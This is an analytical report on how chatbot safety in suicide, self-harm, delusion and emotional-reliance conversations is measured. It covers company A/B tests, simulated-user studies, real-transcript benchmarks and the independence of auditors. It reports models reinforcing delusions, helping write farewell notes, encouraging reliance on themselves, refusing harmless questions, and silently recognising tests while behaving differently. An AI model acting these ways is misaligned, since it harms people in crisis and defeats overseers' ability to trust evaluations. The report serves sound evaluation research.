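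OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-5.1, warning that its A/B tests had "wide error bars" because undesired responses were rare and the tests were relatively small. On suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 Instant did about as well as the October model, but with low statistical confidence. The only high-confidence result was an improvement in emotional reliance for GPT-5.1 Thinking, which had scored slightly worse than its predecessor on that measure in offline tests.

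Offline and online measurements disagreed again for GPT-5.5 Instant. It did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on offline tests of self-harm and emotional reliance, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesired responses online. OpenAI gave no rates or confidence intervals, so the online test may have been too small to detect an increase. The results may also differ because the offline tests ran without the product's other safeguards and used simulated users designed to provoke bad replies. In that case, both could be right, and the model could be slightly worse without most users being affected.

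An A/B test exposes some users to whichever version turns out to be worse. But most companies already release new models in stages, so choosing at random who gets the update first adds little risk, provided the company stops the test if the results look bad.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI can also compare models before releasing the new one. Its method, called resampling, is to have the new model write the last reply in past conversations. Both models can answer the same messages, so neither news coverage nor a change in users can explain a difference between them.

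However, the user never reacts to the new reply, and the older model wrote the earlier ones. The replay may also differ from the real product, for example in how tools work. In GPT-5.5's system card, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It found these biases by having GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations, which should have reproduced the live rates, but some didn't match. The estimates also leave out safeguards beyond the model, so OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower.

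Williams and colleagues also excluded people who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users don't want saved. Someone ashamed of suicidal thoughts might well choose that mode.

Unlike the October post, their study reports absolute rates of bad replies in live traffic. The table gives these rates per 100,000 replies for two Thinking models, along with the forecast the researchers made by resampling.

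| Type of bad reply | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Compared with GPT-5.2's live rates, all three forecasts got the direction of change wrong. The researchers judged direction by comparing two simulations, which cancels some of the errors, and by that measure the self-harm forecast was right. The method's record of 12 correct predictions out of 13 is less relevant here because those cases involved content such as hate and extremism, and none concerned self-harm, delusions or emotional reliance.

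The live rate for emotional reliance rose by a factor of 2.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the samples contained about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. Chance could more easily explain the rise for delusions, because at one graded reply per conversation, 3.5 per 100,000 is only about seven bad replies in the GPT-5.2 sample. Neither comparison was randomized, and the GPT-5.2 conversations took place in December and January while those with GPT-5.4 took place in March, so a change in users or in the system prompt may have contributed.

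Dividing these rates by OpenAI's prevalence estimates doesn't reliably show what share of relevant messages get a bad reply. For self-harm, 3.7 bad replies per 100,000 and 50 relevant messages per 100,000 would give a failure rate of about 7%. But for emotional reliance, there would be 32 bad replies for every 30 relevant messages, which is impossible if both figures use the same definition. The prevalence estimates also date from October 2025 and cover all of ChatGPT, not only the Thinking models. OpenAI would have to publish both numbers from the same sample to make the calculation meaningful.

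OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol will give about 40% fewer undesired mental-health responses than GPT-5.5, a fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. It improves on the October reporting by including both rates. OpenAI also compared one simulation with another, so that errors common to both would largely cancel out. But it used a lenient significance level of 10% and didn't correct for testing many categories at once. With ten categories and no real differences, one would reach significance by chance on average. Two categories did, mental health and sexual content.

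A rate of 0.03% is 30 per 100,000, almost six times GPT-5.4's live rate of 5.2. The models may differ, but a change in measurement probably explains more of the gap. OpenAI says it changed its simulation too much to fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. It also cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to their release. The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given usage patterns to Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, for tests with simulated users.

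### An audit of 20,000 conversations

The most detailed public account of an online measurement covers a much smaller product, Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 Ash conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, to see whether people at risk of suicide or self-injury received crisis resources. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot and a fifth has received research funding from it, so this is a company's study of its own product. It still discloses far more about its methods than OpenAI's post does.

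Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can recommend a crisis line, and a separate classifier can display a banner with crisis resources. The researchers drew a random sample from users who had agreed to share data for research, and ran an automated judge over each conversation four times. The judge flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had already flagged 456 of these, and psychologists reviewed the others. They confirmed 80 cases of risk that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot had provided crisis resources. The three failures all involved self-injury, not suicide.

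The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800. Other denominators give very different results.

| Denominator | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Involving real risk (estimate) | about 200 | 1.5% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The 0.38% understates the failure rate among people at risk, because the 800 conversations include at least 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. The 3.75% overstates it, because it leaves out everyone the classifier caught. The estimate of 200 comes from the best part of the study, in which clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing what the judge or the classifier had flagged. They found risk in six, or 1%, which would be about 200 in the full set.

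All six people had received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues use the rule of three to calculate from this that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involve any risk, so Ash could fail half of the people at risk and still stay near that limit. With no failures in six cases, the true failure rate among people at risk could be as high as 39%. The judge had also flagged all six, but the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. To narrow these ranges, clinicians would have to review thousands of randomly chosen conversations.

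In September, the psychologists reviewed a conversation if the judge had flagged it at least once in four runs. By December they required three flags, because the lower threshold had produced more false alarms than they could handle. All three failures came from September. The judge had flagged each of them at least three times, so the new threshold doesn't explain why December had none. The difference is still weak evidence of improvement, because if three failures fell at random among the 80 confirmed cases, all of them would land in September 17% of the time.

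The audit also found behavior that a test designer might not think of. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for thoughts of self-harm and their urgency. The classifier missed the later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

The researchers also ran Ash and six general-purpose models on four published test sets. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on two of the sets. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for the others. When the tester then claimed that the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 12.3% overall and from 0.4% to 10% for self-harm alone.

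The fourth set measures how directly a model answers 30 questions related to suicide, some of them harmless. Ash gave direct answers 11% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models did so 54% to 68% of the time. Ash's low rate is reassuring for dangerous questions, but it also avoided nearly all the lowest-risk ones, such as requests for national statistics. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in only 25 of 100 attempts. Stamatis and colleagues concede that Ash may be avoiding questions indiscriminately.

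These results and the live audit can't confirm each other, because the test sets measured harmful or direct answers from the model on its own, while the audit checked whether the full product had provided crisis resources. A conversation could pass the audit because Ash gave a hotline number, even if the rest of its reply was poor. The researchers had no live conversations from the other chatbots, so the audit can't show whether people at risk are safer with Ash than with ChatGPT. The audit also didn't cover delusions, mania or emotional reliance, which make up most of OpenAI's October claim.

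## Independent tests with simulated users

Researchers outside the large chatbot companies can't measure live traffic, so most test the models with simulated users. Their results broadly agree with the companies' on obvious crises. Newer models encourage suicide or go along with a delusion much less often than models from 2024 and early 2025. Progress is less clear when the danger is indirect or the user turns down help.

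### The Transluce evaluation

The nonprofit Transluce published the largest of these tests in August 2026. Its 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult edge cases. They talked to 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. This produced more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each.

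Automated graders then checked the conversations for 14 behaviors, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviors have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models also almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, and they did more to connect users with human support.

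Because these are absolute rates, readers can calculate the relative reductions. A fall from 69% to 36% is a 48% reduction, and a fall from 82% to 2% is a 98% reduction. OpenAI's 65-80% is within that range, but this only weakly supports it because OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 released seven weeks apart, while Transluce's comparison covers several companies and up to two years of development.

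Among the newest models, the worst reinforced delusions or mania 18 times as often as the best, so which chatbot a person uses may matter as much as how new it is.

The rates don't apply to ordinary users, because so many of the simulated users were edge cases. Each variant averaged about 650 conversations, or about four with each simulated user, and a different set of 157 users could have raised or lowered every model's rate. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the same user profiles gave each model much the same challenge.

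### Harmful help in a caring reply

Many of the remaining failures occurred when the user presented the situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when the details suggested that the story was about the user. The few cases in which models still gave users practical help preparing for death were mostly of the same kind, such as drafting farewell notes to relatives.

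Transluce rightly calls the use of fiction a gray area. People write about suicide for many reasons, and a chatbot that refused all such requests would fail novelists and grieving relatives. The model has to detect when the story stops being fiction. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task".

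Axios also reported that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behavior in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note anyway. Such mixed replies are an improvement on older models, which more often supplied the harmful material without expressing concern, but they make failure rates harder to interpret.

A reply that contains both a crisis line and a farewell note would pass a test that checks only for crisis resources, as Slingshot's audit of Ash did, but fail one that checks for harmful help. If a test gives a single overall grade, the result depends on how the rubric weighs the crisis line against the note. Transluce avoids this problem by scoring each behavior separately.

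OpenAI told Axios that the evaluation "shows encouraging progress", which is a fair description of the results for delusions and explicit encouragement of suicide.

### Conversations that get worse

SIM-VAIL, in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies, also found improvement in most newer models. Weilnhammer and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a belief, help with a risky plan or an exclusive relationship. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that it had drawn out a clinically relevant failure.

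An automated grader scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 mental-health risks. Overall concern was highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The chatbots scored lower with a control group of simulated healthy adults who wanted the same six things. The scores therefore reflect how the chatbots respond to vulnerable people in particular, not just a general tendency to agree with requests.

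Newer models were generally less concerning than older ones from the same company, except at xAI, whose Grok 4 scored worst of all nine chatbots. This is limited evidence of progress, because the comparison seems to use only four pairs of models, and one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differs in size more than in age. Of the other three pairs, two improved over time (GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5) and xAI's got worse. All nine models were also at least ten months old when the paper appeared. Gemini 2.5, one of the more recent models in the paper, is among the older models that did badly in Transluce's evaluation.

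The chatbots' responses became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The stopping rule biases this result in both directions. A conversation that ends at a failure always has a high score in its last exchange, which exaggerates the rise. But only conversations without an early failure reach the tenth exchange, which makes the later averages look better.

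A follow-up experiment gives firmer evidence that one bad reply leads to others. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which the chatbot had written a seriously concerning reply, replaced that reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than when the original reply stayed in place. The effect is small, but it lasted. Earlier bad replies may also lower new models' scores on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which start from old models' bad replies.

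The researchers work at University College London, the universities of Oxford and Sydney, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI. One is a Microsoft employee and shareholder, and another is a paid consultant to Microsoft AI. A grant from the institute paid for the simulations, and Microsoft AI paid for the clinicians' ratings. The researchers tested nine chatbots, but not Microsoft's Copilot. They published the code and the conversations, so others can repeat the work and add Copilot.

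### After the user refuses help

A chatbot can also get worse on one part of a crisis conversation while improving on others. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies, running the same script 150 times with each. The simulated user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, which ranged from a wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. Each time the chatbot recommended a crisis line, a doctor, a friend or any other outside help, the user declined and said, for example, that they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had refused ten times, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

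In 99.7% of the conversations, the first reply referred the user to help, so a test that graded only first replies would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. They differed widely after the user's first refusal. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence, the number of user refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. With eight of the chatbots, a single refusal was enough to end the referrals in half or more of the conversations.

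The researchers tested an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five pairs. Average persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs. It fell only slightly for Gemini Flash, which started near the maximum, and for the two Claude models, which started close to zero. The table shows two other measures from the same conversations, with the older version's result first.

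| Older and newer version | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Asked about safety, share of replies to refusals | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | 54.7% → 26.0% | 97.4% → 97.0% | 78.7% → 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 66.0% → 20.7% | 97.0% → 99.2% | 89.3% → 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% → 89.3% | 2.0% → 5.1% | 99.3% → 96.7% |
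| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% → 0% | 97.2% → 99.4% | 36.7% → 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% → 0% | 90.7% → 100% | 58.7% → 76.0% |

Whether the newer versions are worse depends on the column. They asked about the user's safety slightly more often than the older ones in four of the five pairs, but returned to the referral more often in only two. The middle column doesn't compare companies on quite equal terms, because a chatbot that gives up early has only one or two refusals to respond to, while Gemini had nearly ten in each conversation. Still, repeating a hotline number ten times while hardly ever asking whether the person is safe doesn't seem ideal either.

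Nepal and colleagues write that it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, and that nobody has tested which way of continuing the conversation makes people more likely to seek help. But they think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify. People trained in suicide prevention learn to ask what is keeping someone from getting help, and the chatbots did this in only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help.

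The same reply can count as a success or a failure under different companies' rules. Anthropic's testers wanted Claude to offer resources "without being overbearing", and mentioning a crisis line for the tenth time probably is overbearing. But the chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. When one simulated user declined a crisis line, Claude Opus 5 asked whether the user was safe but also wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." A grader looking for warmth might approve of that reply, while one applying OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance might want it to remind the user what other people can offer.

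The chatbots adjusted only slightly to the severity of the disclosure. They held out for an average of 1.26 more refusals when the user intended to act than when the user had a passive wish to be dead. They also returned to the referral more often after the change of subject, in 68.4% of conversations compared with 40.0%.

### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how openly the simulated user signals danger. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that in Slingshot's tests of Ash and its competitors, versions of ChatGPT did well when users asked directly about suicide. On subtler prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful replies 42% of the time.

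CCDH had run its own test in August 2025, with researchers posing as three 13-year-olds. One asked about self-harm and suicide, one about eating disorders and one about drugs, each with 20 prepared prompts. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reported that ChatGPT gave harmful advice about half the time. The fall from a half to 42% isn't a trend, because different testers produced the two figures and Slingshot sells a competing product. But both figures are far above the rate at which Transluce saw recent models endorse or facilitate suicide. Prompts like CCDH's largely test whether a chatbot withholds dangerous information from someone who gives a plausible reason for wanting it. A model can fail at this even if it recognizes crises well.

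Strict grading can make the same replies look much worse. *DistressBench*, from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote or revised 6 to 20 criteria for each conversation, such as naming a particular crisis service. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, but met all of them in only 2.3% of conversations. A newspaper could therefore accurately report this model's failure rate as either 29% or 98%.

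In 35.3% of conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still left out at least one step toward help that the clinicians had asked for. TIME covered research with this finding, apparently *DistressBench*, in October 2026. The article, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), describes chatbots as good at spotting distress but prone to leaving out resources. How often they do this depends on what counts as leaving a resource out.

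| What counts as a failure | Share of recognized crises |
|---|---|
| The model leaves out at least one step the clinicians wanted | 35.3% |
| The last reply offers no route to human help | about 6.4% |
| No reply in the conversation offers a route to human help | about 1.9% |

The lower two figures follow from *DistressBench's* finding that, among conversations with a missing step, 18% offered no route to help in the last reply and 5.5% offered none at any point. All three figures are legitimate measures. The first measures how far models fall short of good care, and the last measures how often they never offer a person a route to help.

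Longer conversations also tend to produce lower scores. In *DistressBench*, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several user messages, nearly always three. Some of this gap may arise because *DistressBench* scores only the last reply, so a model that gives a crisis line at the start and doesn't repeat it gets no credit. By contrast, Nepal and colleagues judged every reply separately, so a referral in the first reply counted even if the chatbot didn't repeat it.

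The choice of baseline can also create an apparent improvement. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real chat histories from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and had newer models write the next reply. Every model reinforced delusions less often than the chatbots in the original conversations, but so did GPT-4o when rerun, though it had written most of the original replies. The researchers had selected harmful conversations, so at least part of this drop is regression to the mean, and the GPT-4o rerun is the fairer baseline. They found that some harmful behaviors were less frequent in larger and more recent models, but that there was no steady improvement across all categories.

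| Test | Who writes the user's side | What the main measure counts | Result for newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | A language model, about 20 messages per conversation in total | Each of 14 behaviors separately | Far less reinforcement of delusions or mania |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | A language model that tries to draw out failures, for up to ten exchanges | How concerning the replies are, from 1 to 10 | Better, except for Grok |
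| Nepal and colleagues | A fixed script with up to ten refusals | Refusals before the chatbot stops recommending help | Less persistent |
| Moore and colleagues | Real people, in past conversations | Harmful behaviors in the next reply | Better on some behaviors, with no steady trend |

A chatbot could easily rank first in one test and last in another. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest model in SIM-VAIL, while four later Claude models were among the least persistent in the test with refusals. The two tests covered different models, but they also measured different things, which a single ranking of "the safest chatbot" would hide.

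### Apps and developer access

Most outside testers reach a model through its API, which software developers use to connect their programs to the model. Consumers use an app or website, where the company can add standing instructions, filters, helpline banners and memory of earlier chats. Weilnhammer et al. and Nepal et al. both tested models through APIs and list this as a limitation.

Transluce compared the models in the apps and through the API, using special access that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it for the purpose. Apart from the banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API. API tests are therefore a reasonable guide to how the newest models behave in the products. Users of Claude's website may not get much better replies than Anthropic's figures for the bare model imply, though they do get the banner.

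The companies had withdrawn GPT-4o and the other models of its generation from their apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API. Transluce warns that these models may have behaved differently in the apps, where the safeguards were different. The 69-82% is therefore an estimate of how the older models behaved on their own. Nobody can now test GPT-4o in ChatGPT to find out how often it reinforced delusions there in 2024 or 2025.

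API tests could overstate or understate the improvement for real users. If ChatGPT's safeguards caught some of GPT-4o's bad replies, users saw fewer of them than the API test suggests, and the improvement since then is smaller. But the app's memory and standing instructions may have made GPT-4o's replies worse, in which case the improvement is larger. Moore and colleagues mention both features as possible reasons why GPT-4o did better in their rerun than in the original chats, along with the selection of harmful conversations.

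Even when a test covers current models, the tester may not know which one the app is running. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to get several kinds of harmful content out of chatbots and succeeded less often in ChatGPT's app than through its API. But the app mostly used a smaller model than the one they tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so they couldn't tell whether the app's added safeguards or the different models explained the gap. OpenAI also reroutes sensitive conversations to other models, which creates the same uncertainty about its October claim.

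An auditor who wants to know what users experience therefore needs to test the app and record which model answered before the company replaces that model. A company could make this easier by keeping retired models available to auditors, along with their old instructions and safeguards.

### How realistic the simulated users are

SIM-VAIL's simulated users were fairly convincing. The clinicians who rated its exchanges described 44% as reading like genuine conversation, 36% as broadly plausible and 1% as clearly artificial. But they judged single exchanges, and each message can look real even if the whole conversation doesn't, for instance because the user never gets bored, misunderstands a reply or leaves partway through. The simulated users were also instructed to look for failures, which real people in distress mostly don't do.

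The script that Nepal and colleagues used is less lifelike. Their simulated user has no age, history or circumstances, and refuses help in the same words every time. Real people explain their refusals, soften them or change their minds, and a chatbot might persist longer with someone who says why they don't want to call. But a script gives every chatbot the same refusals in the same order, so a difference between two versions can't come from variation in the simulated user's replies. This may justify the loss of realism when comparing versions.

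Simulated users can also be realistic without being typical. To help Transluce with this problem, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and shared anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real ones. It has also published a dataset describing how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health, which other testers can use to improve their own simulated users.

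Real transcripts avoid some of these problems. Jared Moore, the lead author of *DelusionEval*, decided that simulations weren't enough and began collecting chat logs from people who had been harmed. "We wanted to see how these relational problems are manifesting" in people's conversations, Moore said in Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*. The resulting test uses 589 conversation histories. GPT-5.4's delusional behavior became more common as the researchers gave it more of the preceding conversation, a pattern that short test conversations would miss.

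But the user in a transcript can't react to new replies. After each one, the test returns to what the chatbot originally wrote, so a newer model can't steer the conversation somewhere safer. The histories also come from only 18 people, all of whom reported harm. Simulated users can respond and cover many more situations, while transcripts show what real spirals look like. A tester could combine the two by having a simulated user continue a real history. Anthropic did something similar when it had newer Claude models take over old conversations, but the user didn't answer back.

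### Whether models recognize a test

If a chatbot can tell that it is talking to a simulated user, it may behave better than it would with a real person, and the test would overstate its safety. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked for this and found no conversation in which a chatbot recognized the audit. However, they relied on an automated grader that read the conversations, so they could detect recognition only if the chatbot revealed it.

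Models often recognize tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes general tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for the previous model were 72% and 11%. A check that relied on disclosure would therefore have wrongly suggested that the newer model recognized tests less often.

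The AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that AI systems are losing several of the properties that allow people to monitor them (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). The paper is about AI agents that carry out long tasks, and a conversation with a distressed user may contain fewer clues that it is a test. But a user who refuses help ten times in stock phrases and then changes the subject to medieval castles must be easier to identify as simulated than most.

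Whether models recognize tests matters most for comparisons over time. If a newer model recognizes more tests and is more careful when it does, its failure rate on the test falls even if it treats real users exactly as its predecessor did. Suppose two models both fail with 20% of real users and with 5% of users they take to be simulated. A model that recognizes 30% of the simulated users would fail on 15.5% of the test, and one that recognizes 90% would fail on 6.5%. The second model's failure rate on the test would be 58% lower, even though both fail equally often with real users.

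So far there is little sign that this explains the improvements on mental health. In the test with refusals, the newer models were less persistent, which would be odd if they behaved better when tested, unless respecting the user's wishes counted as better behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor with simulated users, while OpenAI saw no increase in undesired responses with real users. The opposite would have been more likely if the model had behaved better during tests.

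Testers could check directly, at fairly low cost, whether a model's score depends on recognizing simulated users. They could show the model the openings of real and simulated conversations, with the real users' consent, and ask it which are which. If it can't tell them apart, recognition can't explain its score. If it can, the testers could compare its replies to real and simulated users who describe the same problem, and see whether it treats the real ones worse.

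## Access, independence and legal duties in third-party audits

Transluce's evaluation didn't check OpenAI's claim of a 65-80% reduction, and no outsider could do that without OpenAI's help.

### Testing a product and auditing a claim

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, but auditing a company's claim means checking the company's own figure, and the records behind that figure belong to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety claims and evaluating its systems "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". It includes chatbots that facilitate self-harm among the risks auditors should cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes confirming a developer's own assessment from testing its system with independent methods.

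An outside test can't confirm or refute a company's claim. If Transluce had found a 30% reduction, OpenAI could fairly have replied that Transluce used different conversations and rules. A 70% reduction would have matched OpenAI's figure, but possibly by coincidence.

An auditor of the October claim would need at least five things from OpenAI.

| What the auditor needs | What it would help to establish |
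|---|---|
| The test conversations, or a random sample that the auditor draws | How hard the cases are, and whether they favor the new model |
| The full taxonomies | Whether the failures were dangerous replies or small lapses |
| The automated grader and its instructions | How often the auditor's own clinicians agree with it, on old replies and on new ones |
| The August model, with the instructions and safeguards it had at the time | Whether the "before" rate can be reproduced |
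| Counts from live traffic in both periods | The starting rate, and the uncertainty around the reduction |

The easiest data for OpenAI to share would be the number of replies graded and the number that failed in each period. An auditor could use these counts to recalculate the 65% and put a confidence interval around it, but would still be trusting OpenAI's detector and grader. A more thorough auditor would draw stored conversations from both periods and have clinicians grade them without knowing which model wrote each reply.

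Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level. An audit with all five items would probably come close to the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

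### Transluce's agreements

Three companies gave Transluce special access: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each signed a legal agreement with Transluce, which has published the template. Transluce worked from anonymized usage patterns and never saw users' conversations. It released its transcripts, simulated users and rubrics, along with more than a million verdicts from its automated graders, so anyone who distrusts the graders can regrade the transcripts.

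It also published a disclosure under AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard. Evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests thoroughly, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. They must also publish a conflict-of-interest policy. An evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still use a bad grader.

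Transluce helped create AEF-1, the standard it reports against. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce among the eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued the standard. The standard's first author, Conrad Stosz, also works at Transluce. This is a little like OpenAI grading ChatGPT against its own taxonomies. But Transluce has published its disclosure and the agreement template, and the European AI Office, which had no part in founding the forum, has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

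The evaluation could check only a small part of what OpenAI announced in October 2025.

| Part of the October claim | Could Transluce check it? |
|---|---|
| Newer models give fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Partly, using its own cases and rules |
| Undesired responses about psychosis, mania and suicide fell by 65% in live traffic | No, because it received patterns of use, not graded replies from before and after the update |
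| Undesired responses about emotional reliance fell by about 80% | No, for the same reason, and its simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic |
| Scores on OpenAI's automated tests rose, for example from 27% to 92% | No, because it used neither OpenAI's cases nor its grader |
| About 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | No, because OpenAI scanned the chats itself |

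On the first row, Transluce's results support the direction of the change that OpenAI's clinicians found, but not its size. Transluce can't be blamed for the other rows, because it set out to compare models from many companies, not to check one company's ten-month-old announcement.

### Who pays the auditor

According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 6% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from AI developers themselves, and as of November 2026 it had never done a paid evaluation. The policy doesn't rule out paid work, but Transluce would have to disclose it.

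Several other rules limit the donors' influence. Transluce does not accept money that would give a funder editorial control or rule out a line of research. It holds no shares in AI developers, and people who work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in one may not evaluate that developer's systems. When it publishes findings about a system, it discloses funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, and the employees of either.

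These safeguards are strong, but they can't remove the conflict of interest. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies that Transluce evaluates, provided 38% of its revenue, and Anthropic's employees gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's. Many of these donors presumably own shares in their employer, and a damaging report could reduce the value of those shares. Transluce also works with companies it evaluates. Its fundraising page on Manifund, a charitable funding site, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines as users of Docent, its tool for analyzing AI agents, and all three had models in the mental-health evaluation. Nothing suggests that any of this changed the results, and anyone can examine the transcripts to check.

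Medical research offers the best evidence on how much funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers, found that studies sponsored by drug and device manufacturers reported favorable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies, and favorable conclusions 34% more often. Standard measures of trial quality, such as whether researchers randomized patients properly, didn't explain these differences.

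A sponsor can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by choosing a weak comparator, a convenient dose or a flattering outcome measure. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) looked at trials, most of them sponsored by a manufacturer, that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall result favored the sponsor's drug. The paper's title, *Why olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine*, describes results that can't all be right.

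This evidence is about companies that pay for studies of their own products, so it probably overstates the risk from unrestricted personal donations. It applies much more directly to the October claim, for which OpenAI chose the baseline, the cases, the rules and the graders. It also suggests that an auditor's freedom to choose the comparison matters at least as much as who funds the audit.

Other auditors have stricter funding rules. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), run by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But it accepts API credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common pool, or that "auditees can pay but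 not select" their auditor. Either arrangement would make an auditor's next contract depend less on pleasing the company it audits. The second would also stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

### Privacy, leaks and cost

The most serious objection to auditing live traffic is that it would expose things people have told a chatbot and nobody else. Someone who has described a suicide attempt to ChatGPT hasn't agreed to let an outside researcher read about it, and removing their name may not hide who they are.

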